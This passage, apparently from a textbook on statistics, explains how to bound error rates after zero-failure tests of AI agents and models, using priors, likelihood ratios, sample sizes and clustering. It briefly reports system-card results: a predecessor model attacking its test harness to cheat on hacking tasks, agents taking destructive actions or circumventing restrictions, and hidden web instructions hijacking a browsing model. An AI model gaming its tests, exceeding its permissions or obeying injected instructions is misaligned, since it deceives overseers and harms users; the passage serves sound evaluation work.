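A hundred clean cases move each probability by only five to seven percentage points, while the choice of prior moves it by up to 66 points. The second prior closely resembles the one that Winkler and colleagues used. Akande comments that it largely assumes the conclusion people hope for, and advises great care with any prior whose *a* is below 1 when the data contain no events. The last column is somewhat reassuring, because a single reaction cuts the most optimistic prior's 88 percent to 16 percent, but no such correction can happen when a test finds no errors.

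### A newborn's positive test

Winkler and colleagues became interested in clean records because James Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders. The disorder affects perhaps 1 in 250,000 babies, and the programme had already screened about 13,000 newborns without a positive result. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes how they tried to work out the probability that Casey had the disorder.

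The answer depends on the false-positive rate *f*, the share of healthy babies who test positive. If the test detects every real case, the probability that a baby with a positive result has the disorder is

prevalence / (prevalence + (1 − prevalence) × *f*)

The observed false-positive rate was zero, which gives a probability of 100 percent. The rule of three puts the upper bound on *f* at 3 in 13,000, and at that bound the probability is 1.7 percent (the 2002 paper gives 0.018). The range from 1.7 to 100 percent is too wide to be much help to a worried family.

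Smith and colleagues consulted the researchers who had developed the test and settled on a Beta(1, 999) prior, with a mean of 1 false positive per 1,000 healthy babies. The 13,000 clean results update it to Beta(1, 13,999), with a mean of 1 in 14,000. Casey then has a 5.3 percent probability of having the disorder, about three times the figure from the rule of three.

Using the upper bound on the test's false-positive rate is cautious if the worry is too many false alarms. But a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence, so the same bound understates the danger to the baby. Winkler and colleagues therefore advise people to be "candid" instead of "conservative", and to use the whole posterior in later calculations. The same problem would arise if an automatic monitor ran on an AI agent for months without a false alarm and then raised its first alarm. Anyone who used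 the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be too quick to dismiss the warning.

The 5.3 percent also depends on the prior. With the same prior mean of 1 in 1,000 but more certainty about it, the posterior mean is 1 in 2,300, and Casey's probability falls to 0.9 percent. With a prior mean of 1 in 4,000 and less certainty, the posterior mean is 1 in 30,000, and the probability is 10.7 percent. These priors are all reasonable, yet the resulting probabilities differ by up to a factor of twelve. One earlier false positive among the 13,000 babies would have halved the original estimate to 2.7 percent.

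Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy, so she was the programme's first false positive. We can't tell from this which prior was best, because she was likely to be healthy under all three.

### Who supplies the prior

The argument for using a prior is that the rule of three ignores what is already known about an agent. It gives the same bound for ten clean refunds whether the agent is a minor update of one that has worked well for years or comes from a vendor whose last three products failed. A prior can also count against an agent, as it did in the marketplace where most agents were bad. In a letter about the 2002 paper, Browne wanted a better simple formula for investigators who won't consider a prior. Winkler replied that small samples make prior information more important and create an obligation to think hard about it.

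Eddings called it dubious to represent ignorance by a probability distribution. His reading of the exact bound, which uses a cut-off of one twentieth, needs no prior. Other cut-offs work the same way, and one eighth and one thirty-second give limits of 19 and 29 percent after ten clean refunds. But Eddings agreed that decisions call for realistic priors. Winkler answered that people usually do have to make a decision, and that many can't combine a prior with the data in their heads. He agreed that experimenters should publish the whole curve (1 − *p*)^*n*, but he also wanted them to commit to a prior and show how other reasonable priors would change the conclusion.

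That advice works best when the person who supplies the prior has nothing to gain from the answer. In a promotion decision, that person may be the vendor or a manager who is tired of approving refunds. In Jovanovic and Levy's more general formula, a Beta(1, *b*) prior gives a 95th percentile of about 3/(*n* + *b*) after *n* clean trials, so *b* works much like a number of extra clean trials. A manager who has only ten clean refunds and tolerates a 1 percent error rate can reach 3/300, or 1 percent, by choosing *b* = 290. A vendor who insists on *b* = 999 gets a 95th percentile of 0.30 percent both before and after the ten refunds.

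If the vendor has records of 999 checked refunds under the same conditions, the shop can ask to see them and count them as trials. Otherwise, *b* is an opinion given the weight of 999 trials. Translating a prior into imaginary trials lets an outsider judge how much of a low bound comes from testing. This works less well when *a* is far below 1 because, as with the contrast agent, a prior worth only a few dozen imaginary cases can still reflect a strong opinion.

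Smith and colleagues would prefer to question the people who know a test best before the screening programme begins. An interviewer might ask these experts whether they would rather bet on a coin landing heads or on a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000. The experts should allow for human error, which may matter more than the chemistry when the test is very accurate. If they disagree, the analyst can report a result for each expert, since the same action may be right under all the results.

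Setting the prior in advance at least prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the result. In Casey's case, the researchers chose their priors after they knew the screening results. Setting the prior in advance doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the people who know a new system best are often the people who built it. The prior for Casey's test, for example, drew on its developers. Some engineers of safety-critical systems respond by using the least favourable prior that is compatible with a few agreed facts. If a shop and a vendor don't trust each other, the ordinary bound has the advantage that neither has to accept the other's opinion.

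### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

It is also possible to report how far a test should move anyone's belief and leave the starting point to the reader. Kaur does this by comparing two error rates, one that would make a system unsafe, *p*ᵤ, and a lower one that would be acceptable, *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For a clean record of *n* independent trials it is

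[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the system is acceptable.

In Kaur's main example, a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. The unsafe rate is 0.1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.05 percent. An unsafe model would produce this clean result 59 percent of the time and an acceptable one 77 percent of the time, so the ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 44 percent. For small error rates, the ratio is close to *e* raised to the power −*n*(*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ), so it depends on the number of trials multiplied by the gap between the two rates.

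Kaur also works out the ratio for a single harmful answer among the 520. An unsafe model is twice as likely as an acceptable one to fail on any given prompt, so the failure multiplies the odds by 2, and the 519 clean answers then reduce them. The balance between these effects changes with the error rates:

| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Ratio after no harmful answers | Ratio after one harmful answer |
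|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

For rare harms, in the bottom row, a clean result hardly changes the odds, and one failure nearly doubles them. As harm becomes more common, the clean result becomes stronger evidence. The two results are equally strong at an unsafe rate of about

ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)]

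where *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one. With 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5, this crossing point is 1.33 harmful answers per 1,000. Suppose two laboratories each run 520 prompts on the same model, and one gets a clean result while the other finds one harmful answer. At the crossing point, the two results cancel out. If the unsafe rate is higher than that, the clean result outweighs the failure, and if it is lower, the failure outweighs the clean result. The crossing point falls in proportion as the test grows. For a test of only ten refunds it is about 7 percent.

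Kaur states that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure, but it outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is between 1.33 and 2.67 per 1,000. The upper limit is twice the crossing point, where, as Kaur notes, a single failure stops counting against the model. At an unsafe rate of 1 percent, for example, an unsafe model would produce about five harmful answers in 520, so a single failure is fewer than expected and points towards the acceptable rate. The clean result points the same way and carries 1.4 times as much evidence.

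All of these ratios concern how often a model fails, not whether it can produce a certain harmful output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. One failure that testers can reproduce nearly settles whether it can, while a clean result on rare harms barely changes the answer. If the testers' procedure would wrongly report such a failure 5 percent of the time, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 20. Kaur warns against comparing this 20 with the 0.77 to play down clean results, because the two ratios concern different questions.

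The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on a prior, but it does depend on which two rates are compared. Kaur sets one rate at half the other because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction in harm. If we compare an unsafe rate of 1 percent with an acceptable rate of 0.01 percent, the same 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.006. That would be very strong evidence, but only against a failure rate of 1 percent. A laboratory could make its test look powerful by choosing an unsafe rate higher than anyone feared, so readers need to see both rates next to the ratio.

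The decision to deploy a model also depends on the prior. In Kaur's decision rule, a laboratory deploys a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*, where *L* is how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay unnecessarily. If *L* is 100, a laboratory that starts from even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. A laboratory that starts from odds of 1 to 80 needs a ratio of 0.8 or less, so the 520 clean prompts, which give a ratio of 0.77, would be enough.

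## How many clean cases a claim needs

Anyone who has set a tolerated rate can run the rule of three backwards and find out, before the test starts, how many clean cases it will take. The exact 95 percent bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*. If *p* is the tolerated rate and we solve for *n* instead, the number of clean cases has to be

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If the shop's manager tolerates a serious error in 1 percent of refunds, the formula gives 298.07. We round up to 299, because 298 clean refunds would leave the upper bound very slightly above 1 percent. Replacing 0.05 with 0.10 or 0.01 gives the numbers for 90 and 99 percent confidence:

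| Tolerated rate | Clean cases, 90% confidence | Clean cases, 95% confidence | Clean cases, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Lowering the tolerated rate tenfold takes about ten times as many clean cases. A shop with 200 refunds a day could collect 299 checked refunds in two days and 2,995 in 15 days, but 29,956 would take five months.

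Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same formula for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If a company tolerates errors in 0.1 percent of critical fields, such as amounts and account numbers, the software has to read 2,995 such fields without a mistake. Each field, rather than each document, counts as a trial, but fields from one supplier's invoices tend to go wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent fields.

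The formula also shows how far a small pilot is from its goal. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that reconfigure computer networks, where a careless change can break someone else's service. They used the rule of three to plan a few hundred runs per setting, enough to claim that fewer than 1 percent of runs cause such damage if all were clean. Network operators want a rate closer to 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean runs to claim. The pilot had between 4 and 20 runs per setting. None damaged an existing service, so the upper bound on the damage rate is 53 percent for a setting with 4 runs and 14 percent for one with 20.

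### Choosing the tolerated rate

People often tolerate 1 percent because it is a round number. It makes more sense to start from the work that the agent will do once nobody is checking it. If the agent will take *M* actions, and the person responsible wants to expect fewer than *E* serious errors among them, the tolerated rate is *E*/*M*. The rule of three then gives

*n* ≈ 3*M*/*E*

The shop handles about 6,000 refunds a month. If the manager could accept 60 serious errors a month, 300 clean refunds would be enough. To expect fewer than six errors, the manager would need 3,000 clean refunds, and to expect fewer than one, 18,000. The employee would have to check every refund for three months to justify one month without checks. At any volume, expecting less than one error takes three times as many clean cases as planned actions.

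Costs can also determine the tolerated rate. Lonkar compares the expected loss with and without a human review. Suppose an error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and an item that someone has reviewed still has a chance *r* of being wrong. Skipping the review is then cheaper on average if the error rate is below

*r* + *c*/*L*

If a check costs 50 cents in employee time, a serious error costs the shop $100, and 0.1 percent of refunds are still wrong after a check, the break-even rate is 0.1 + 0.5, or 0.6 percent. Showing that the agent is below that rate takes 498 clean refunds. Giving up a cheaper check takes more evidence because the break-even rate is lower. If the check cost only 25 cents, the rate would be 0.35 percent and the test would need 855 clean refunds.

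This comparison is suitable only for errors whose losses the shop can absorb, because an average loss means little if the first error could close the shop.

### The chance of at least one error

A low error rate per action can still make an error almost certain over many actions. At a rate of 0.5 percent, an agent that handles 1,000 refunds has a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.995^1000) of making at least one serious error, and it makes five on average. Even an agent that meets the stricter standard of one expected error per 1,000 refunds has a 63 percent chance of making at least one.

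Some errors are so bad that the main concern is whether one happens at all. An agent that deletes the customer database does most of the damage the first time. For such errors, it is better to set a limit on the chance of even one over the whole period of use.

Suppose the shop wants at most a 5 percent chance of any such error in its next 1,000 actions. If we treat each batch of 1,000 actions as a single trial, the formula for a tolerated rate of 5 percent gives 58.4 clean batches, or about 58,400 clean actions. For a 1 percent chance, the shop needs about 298,000. That is roughly a hundred times the 3,000 clean actions it would need to expect less than one error, although people might describe both standards as "practically no errors."

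### How often a good system fails

These sample sizes protect the shop from promoting a bad agent but do much less to keep a good agent from failing. Even a reliable system makes an occasional error, and a single error fails a zero-error test.

A system whose true error rate is a fraction *f* of the tolerated rate has about a 0.05^*f* chance of passing a test sized for 95 percent confidence. It passes 22 percent of the time if its error rate is half the tolerated rate, 55 percent if it is a fifth, and 74 percent if it is a tenth. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a system needs an error rate about 1/58 of the tolerated rate.

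A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a system is unacceptable. A manager who suspects bad luck may want to rerun the test, but each rerun gives an unacceptable system another chance to pass. A system with exactly the tolerated error rate passes each test 5 percent of the time, so it is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts. The manager can avoid this problem by counting the errors and cases from all the attempts together.

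A developer can also make the system more cautious until the errors disappear. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, propose this for software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. The software calls a shop assistant whenever its estimate is below a threshold. They set the threshold just above the highest estimate for any minor in the test, so that none gets through. They then measure how many adults the software would stop unnecessarily.

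In a simulation with 60 minors, the threshold was 23.4 years, and the software stopped 18 percent of adults aged 18 to 50. With 600 minors, a single badly overestimated age raised the threshold to 26.9, and the software stopped 29 percent. A third simulation had 1,500 minors but no such outlier, and the threshold was 25.1. Testing more minors gives a stronger guarantee, but one outlier can affect how many adults have to wait for an assistant more than the size of the test does.

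The usual bound still holds for a single threshold chosen after seeing the results, although Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing it this way could make the software seem more reliable than it is. If the minors in the test are a random sample of those who will use the tills, the chance that more than a share *p* of future minors would get estimates above the highest of *n* test estimates is again (1 − *p*)^*n*. A developer who adjusts several settings to fit the test cases loses this guarantee and needs fresh cases.

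### Tests that allow errors

A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer to good systems and just as strict with bad ones. To design a test that allows up to *k* errors, we look for the sample size at which a system at the tolerated rate would make *k* errors or fewer only 5 percent of the time. If the tolerated rate is small and such a system makes *m* errors on average, the condition for one allowed error is

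*e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*) = 0.05

The 1 in the brackets stands for a clean record and the *m* for a record with one error. The solution is *m* = 4.74, so the test needs about 4.7/*p* cases instead of 3/*p*. Allowing two errors adds a term *m*²/2 to the brackets and raises the multiplier to 6.3, and for three errors it is 7.8. The table gives the approximate test sizes for a tolerated rate of 0.1 percent, and the chance that better systems pass:

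| Errors allowed | Multiplier | Cases | Passes with half the tolerated rate | Passes with a fifth | Passes with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3,000 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4,750 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6,300 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7,800 | 46% | 93% | 99% |

Suppose the shop tolerates a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 refunds, and the agent's true rate is 1 in 5,000. The agent is five times better than it needs to be, but it passes a test of 2,995 refunds that allows no errors only 55 percent of the time. In a test of 6,300 refunds that allows up to two errors, it makes 1.26 errors on average and passes 87 percent of the time. An agent at the tolerated rate passes either test about 5 percent of the time. The longer test takes the shop about 16 more days of checking, which is probably worth it to avoid a nearly even chance of rejecting a good agent.

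Allowing two or three errors helps less when a system's true error rate is half the tolerated rate. To give such a system an 80 percent chance of passing at a tolerated rate of 1 percent, the shop would need about 1,940 cases and would have to allow 12 errors. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) shows how steeply the required number of runs rises with the number of failures in tests of control programs for simulated robots. It counts a run as a failure if the robot breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task, so a program can't pass by stopping. To show with 90 percent confidence that its failure rate is no more than 5 percent, a program with no failures needs 45 runs, and programs with one, two or three failures need 77, 105 and 132. A program with 100 failures needs 2,275 runs, and its observed failure rate is then 4.4 percent, close to the limit.

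The tester has to set the size of the test and the number of allowed errors in advance. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding runs only while a program still has a realistic chance of passing. But suppose a tester checks the results after 45 runs and, if the program hasn't passed, again after 77, 105 and 132. A program that fails exactly 5 percent of the time would pass at one of those four checks about 20 percent of the time, which is twice the risk that 90 percent confidence allows. A tester who might want to extend the test needs a stricter limit at each check.

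Ivrissimtzis and colleagues object to allowing errors in a test because the cause of an error is ambiguous. An age-estimation system may fail on a photo because the system is poor or because the photo is blurred, and a test that allows three errors treats both the same. Where testing is cheap and easy to repeat, they would rather build a good test set and insist on no errors. A good test set does remove errors caused by flawed test cases, but a system that errs once in 5,000 cases through its own flaws still has a 45 percent chance of failing a 2,995-case test that allows no errors.

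### Several claims at once

An agent in a real shop may change addresses, cancel orders and send vouchers as well as issue refunds. The manager could test each class of action separately and promote the agent in each class where it passes. Suppose there are 20 classes, and the agent's true error rate is just above the tolerated 1 percent in all of them. It has a 5 percent chance of completing 299 clean cases in a given class, so on average it will earn one promotion it shouldn't have, and the chance that it earns at least one is 64 percent.

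The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent risk by the number of claims. With 20 claims, each test gets a risk of 0.25 percent:

| Claims tested | Risk for each claim | Multiplier of 1/*p* | Clean cases per claim at a tolerated rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.0 | 299 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.6 | 459 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 6.0 | 597 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 7.6 | 757 |

The number of cases per claim rises slowly as claims are added, because it depends on the logarithm of the risk allowed for each claim. With 20 claims, each needs only twice as many cases as a single claim would. The total is still large because a checked refund is no evidence about address changes. The shop would need 11,940 clean cases to cover all 20 classes.

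Correcting for multiple tests can change whether a program passes. GS and colleagues ran each robot program 10,000 times under each of nine combinations of disturbances to its sensors and movements. Under one combination, a program failed 464 times. Without the correction, the 90 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 4.9 percent, just below the tolerated 5 percent. With the correction for nine tests, the bound is 5.1 percent, so the program does not pass under that combination.

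Whether the shop needs the correction depends on what it will do with the results. Lonkar proposes separate limits for errors in amounts, account numbers, plus and minus signs, currencies and several other features, because software that misread every amount could still score well overall if it got everything else right. Under this proposal, the software has to meet every limit before it can work without human review.

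Software with even one error rate above the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that rate, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. A decision that requires passing every test therefore needs no correction to keep bad software out. The correction matters when people rely on the bounds separately. Lonkar points out that several 95 percent bounds don't give 95 percent confidence that all of them hold. With seven independent bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 30 percent.

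Requiring a system to pass every test, however, often rejects good systems. If software makes each of seven kinds of error at a tenth of the tolerated rate, it has a 74 percent chance of passing any one zero-error test. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all seven is only 12 percent. Allowing two errors in each test, which requires larger samples, raises that chance to about 83 percent.

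The same cases can sometimes support claims about several kinds of error. If the employee checks 299 refunds for three kinds of error (wrong customer, wrong amount and double payment) and finds none, the shop can treat the three as one kind and say with 95 percent confidence that their combined rate is below 1 percent. The rate of each kind can't be higher than the combined rate, so the 299 refunds support all three claims without a correction for making several claims at once.

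### What published safety tests can support

Kaur applied these sample sizes to eight public test suites that developers use to evaluate the safety of language models. The only thing that differs between the suites in the calculation is the number of prompts. For a tolerated rate of 1 percent, the standard is 299 clean prompts, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. For 0.1 percent it is 2,995, and none of them is. The figures for three of the suites show the difference:

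| Test suite | Prompts | Bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

A laboratory with a clean result on AdvBench can say that the rate of harmful answers to prompts of this kind is below about 1 in 174, but not that it is below 1 in 1,000.

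These bounds treat every prompt as an independent trial, but many prompts in such suites are variations on the same few templates. The suites also don't all measure the same thing, as Kaur acknowledges. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so a perfect score bounds the rate of wrong choices, not the rate of harmful answers. XSTest, another of the eight, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too often.

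Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the previous one, which takes far more data than bounding one model's error rate. Kaur calculates that a laboratory needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance is 23 percent with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 59 percent with SafetyBench's 2,100. AdvBench is large enough to show that a model's rate is below 1 percent but too small to show reliably that the rate has halved.

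The published results are often too vague for either calculation. In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one measure of harmful behaviour reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine disclosures explained how far the results depended on each other. Kaur proposes a reporting template in which laboratories would give the number of responses per prompt, the upper bound, and the numbers of harmful results and trials in the same unit. Laboratories already have most of this information when they finish a test.

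Some newer documents contain enough detail to work out a bound. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the safety tests of a model that the company offers in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards. Several tests found no errors or very few:

| Test | Errors | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 refuses a harmless question about elections | 0 | 300 prompts | 0.99% |
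| Fable 5.1 obeys hidden instructions while browsing, with safeguards | 0 | 110 scenarios | 2.7% |
| The same test, counted by attempt | 0 | 1,100 attempts | 0.27% |
| Fable 5.1 obeys hidden instructions while operating a computer | 2 | 2,800 attempts | 0.22% |

The bound in the first row assumes that the model answered each prompt once. The same results include a refusal rate of 0.17 percent for an older model, Claude Opus 5. That is one in 600, so Opus 5 probably answered each of the 300 prompts twice.

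The election results also show the weakness of the usual margin of error. On 300 harmful requests about elections, Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt responded harmlessly 99.67 percent of the time, which is consistent with one harmful answer. Anthropic gives this figure a margin of plus or minus 0.66 points, which extends to an impossible 100.33 percent. The margin implies that the rate of harmful answers is at most about 1 percent, but the exact upper bound after one error in 300 is 1.6 percent. The scores of 0 and 100 percent have no margin, so a reader could easily mistake them for the most certain results in the table.

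In the browsing test, attackers hid instructions in web pages to trick the model into acting against its user. Each of the 110 scenarios ran ten times, so the bound is ten times lower if we count the 1,100 attempts instead of the scenarios. We can use the lower figure only if the attempts are independent. That seems unlikely, because when Anthropic switched the safeguards off, all 29 successful attacks came from 10 of the scenarios.

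The multiplier of 6.3 applies to the computer-use test, which had two errors in 2,800 attempts. The observed rate is 0.07 percent, but the upper bound is 6.3/2,800, or 0.22 percent, three times as high. This bound needs even more caution than the one for browsing because the attempts covered only 14 scenarios.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several rates of 0.0 percent, but its text doesn't give the number of trials behind them. In simulated office work, for example, GPT-6 Astra's rates of destructive actions and of getting around restrictions were both 0.0 percent. In another test, the model could cheat on very hard hacking problems by attacking the surrounding test system. It never did, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks in this test doesn't establish that the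 model would respect every limit in real use.

Nobody can calculate a bound for these results without the number of trials. A figure of 0.0 percent may not even mean zero errors, because one error in more than 2,000 trials also rounds to 0.0. Readers can sometimes work out a rough minimum number of trials from the other figures. In the office test with the default instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol got around restrictions 0.2 percent of the time. If that figure is a simple share of trials, rounded to one decimal place, there were at least 401 trials. If GPT-6 Astra went through the same number and made no errors, its upper bound would be about 0.75 percent or lower.

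## When cases are not independent

The number of cases isn't enough to bound the error rate if the cases resemble each other. Suppose the refund agent has handled 300 refunds without a serious error, and 200 of them were for the same model of faulty kettle at the same price. If the agent gets the first kettle refund right, it will probably get the other 199 right too, so they add much less evidence than 199 different refunds would.

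When cases are similar, errors come in clumps, which makes a test with no errors more likely. An agent that errs in 1 percent of refunds, independently, has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without an error. Suppose instead that the refunds come in 30 batches of ten, and the agent gets every refund wrong in 1 percent of batches and none wrong in the rest. Its long-run error rate is still 1 percent, but its chance of completing all 300 without an error is 0.99^30, or 74 percent. The same happens when prompts share a template, when requests come from one user or concern one document, or when a single cause, such as a faulty price list, affects many cases.

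### The design effect

A cluster is a group of *m* related trials. The within-cluster correlation, *ρ*, measures how closely the results in a cluster agree. At *ρ* = 0 the results are independent, and at *ρ* = 1 they are all the same. For rare errors, *ρ* is roughly the chance that a second trial in a cluster produces an error if the first one did.

The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

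design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the observed error rate. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. Even a weak correlation matters in a large cluster, because each trial is correlated with *m* − 1 others, where *m* is the cluster size. Kaur calculates that when the correlation within clusters, *ρ*, is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of ten and 3.4 for clusters of 25. With clusters of 25, the effective sample size is therefore only 29 percent of the number of trials.

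### Four bounds for one clean record

Suppose a laboratory writes 120 templates, makes 25 prompts from each, and gets no harmful answers to the 3,000 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent. If results within a template have a correlation of *ρ* = 0.1, the effective sample size is 3,000/3.4, or 882, and the bound rises to 0.34 percent.

Kaur calls this substitution a first-order approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own error rate. These rates follow a beta distribution, the kind of curve that served as a prior for the contrast agent. Its parameters *a* and *b* add up to 1/*ρ* − 1, which is 9 here, and its mean *a*/9 is the overall error rate *p*. The chance that all 25 prompts from one template are clean is

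(*b*/9) × ((*b* + 1)/10) × … × ((*b* + 24)/33)

We raise this to the power of 120, set the result to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives 0.20 percent.

In the worst case, all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together. The laboratory then has only 120 independent cases, and the bound is 3/120, or 2.5 percent.

| Method | Upper bound | Average number of errors in 3,000 prompts at that rate |
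|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 0.10% | 3 |
| Beta-binomial, *ρ* = 0.1 | 0.20% | 6 |
| Design effect, *ρ* = 0.1 | 0.34% | 10 |
| Each template as one case | 2.5% | 75 |

A clean record has a 5 percent chance when we expect about three templates to contain an error, however many errors each of them contains. With independent prompts, an affected template nearly always has just one error, so three templates mean three errors. In the beta-binomial model it has two on average, and in the worst case it has 25. The bound is therefore about

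3 × (average number of errors per affected template) / *n*

The design effect uses 3.4 instead of the plain average of two because it is based on the variance, which gives more weight to templates with many errors. We would get 3.4 by picking errors at random and averaging the number of errors in their templates, so a template with ten errors would count ten times. The plain average is the right one for a clean record, so the design effect overstates the bound here.

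The beta-binomial figure also depends on the shape of the beta distribution. If a few templates fail on a tenth of their prompts and the rest never fail, *ρ* is again about 0.1, but the bound is 0.27 percent. If a very few templates always fail and the other errors are scattered, the bound is 0.11 percent for the same *ρ*. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in 52 families of ten with *ρ* = 0.1, a clean result would give a bound of 1.1 percent with the design effect and 0.8 percent with the beta-binomial model, so only the beta-binomial model would support a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent.

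Kaur's reporting template asks for the exact bound on the nominal number of trials, a second bound that models the clustering, and the value of *ρ*. For the 3,000 prompts, the laboratory would report 0.10 and 0.20 percent. The difficulty is that a clean record contains no information about *ρ*, because there are no errors to show whether they come in clumps. The value has to come from somewhere else, and the bound is sensitive to it:

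| *ρ* | Design effect | Bound with the design effect | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.22% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.34% | 0.20% |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 0.82% | 0.40% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 1.3% | 0.65% |
| 1 | 25 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A laboratory with no evidence about *ρ* should also report 2.5 percent, because that bound holds for any correlation within templates, as long as the templates are independent of each other.

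Failures in an earlier version of the system can supply the missing evidence about how errors clump. In the browsing test of Claude Fable 5.1, the 29 attacks that succeeded without safeguards came from 10 scenarios, or 2.9 per affected scenario. If errors clump the same way with safeguards on, the 1,100 clean attempts give a bound of 3 × 2.9/1,100, or 0.8 percent. That is between the 0.27 percent from counting attempts and the 2.7 percent from counting scenarios.

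Adding new templates helps more than adding variations on existing ones. In the beta-binomial example, writing 250 prompts per template instead of 25 would lower the bound from 0.20 to 0.08 percent. Putting the same effort into 1,200 templates of 25 prompts each would lower it to 0.02 percent.

### One prompt many times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If the shop gives its agent the same refund request 300 times and all 300 results are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that request is 1 percent. For refunds in general, the shop has tested only one case, so the upper bound is 95 percent.

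Running 300 different requests once each bounds the average error rate across requests. It can't show whether every request fails one time in a hundred or one request in a hundred always fails, because a clean record is equally likely either way. The distinction matters when somebody can retry. An attacker who finds a prompt that works one time in a hundred can keep sending it until it works. To look for such weaknesses, testers need to run the same prompt many times.

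The test results for Claude 2 mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), said the model was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses but gave no counts. The model card reported four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each prompt. According to Kaur, the exact two-sided 95 percent interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

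Users, however, are exposed to the rate per response, which is unknown. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. If the flag depended on an average of the five responses, unflagged prompts may have produced harmful responses too. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one flagged prompt. Kaur reads this as a verbal description of within-cluster correlation. It also means that the 1,640 responses can't be treated as independent.

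### A red-teaming campaign is one trial

An expert red-teamer, who tests a system by trying to make it misbehave, may send a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, and get nothing harmful. Kaur counts this as one trial. The prompts are not independent, because the expert drops approaches that fail and pursues ones that look promising. They also don't share a common error rate, since the last prompt may be much better aimed than the first. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Counting each prompt as a trial would make *n* a hundred instead of one, and Kaur considers this kind of miscounting the most likely way to misuse these calculations in the evaluator's favour.

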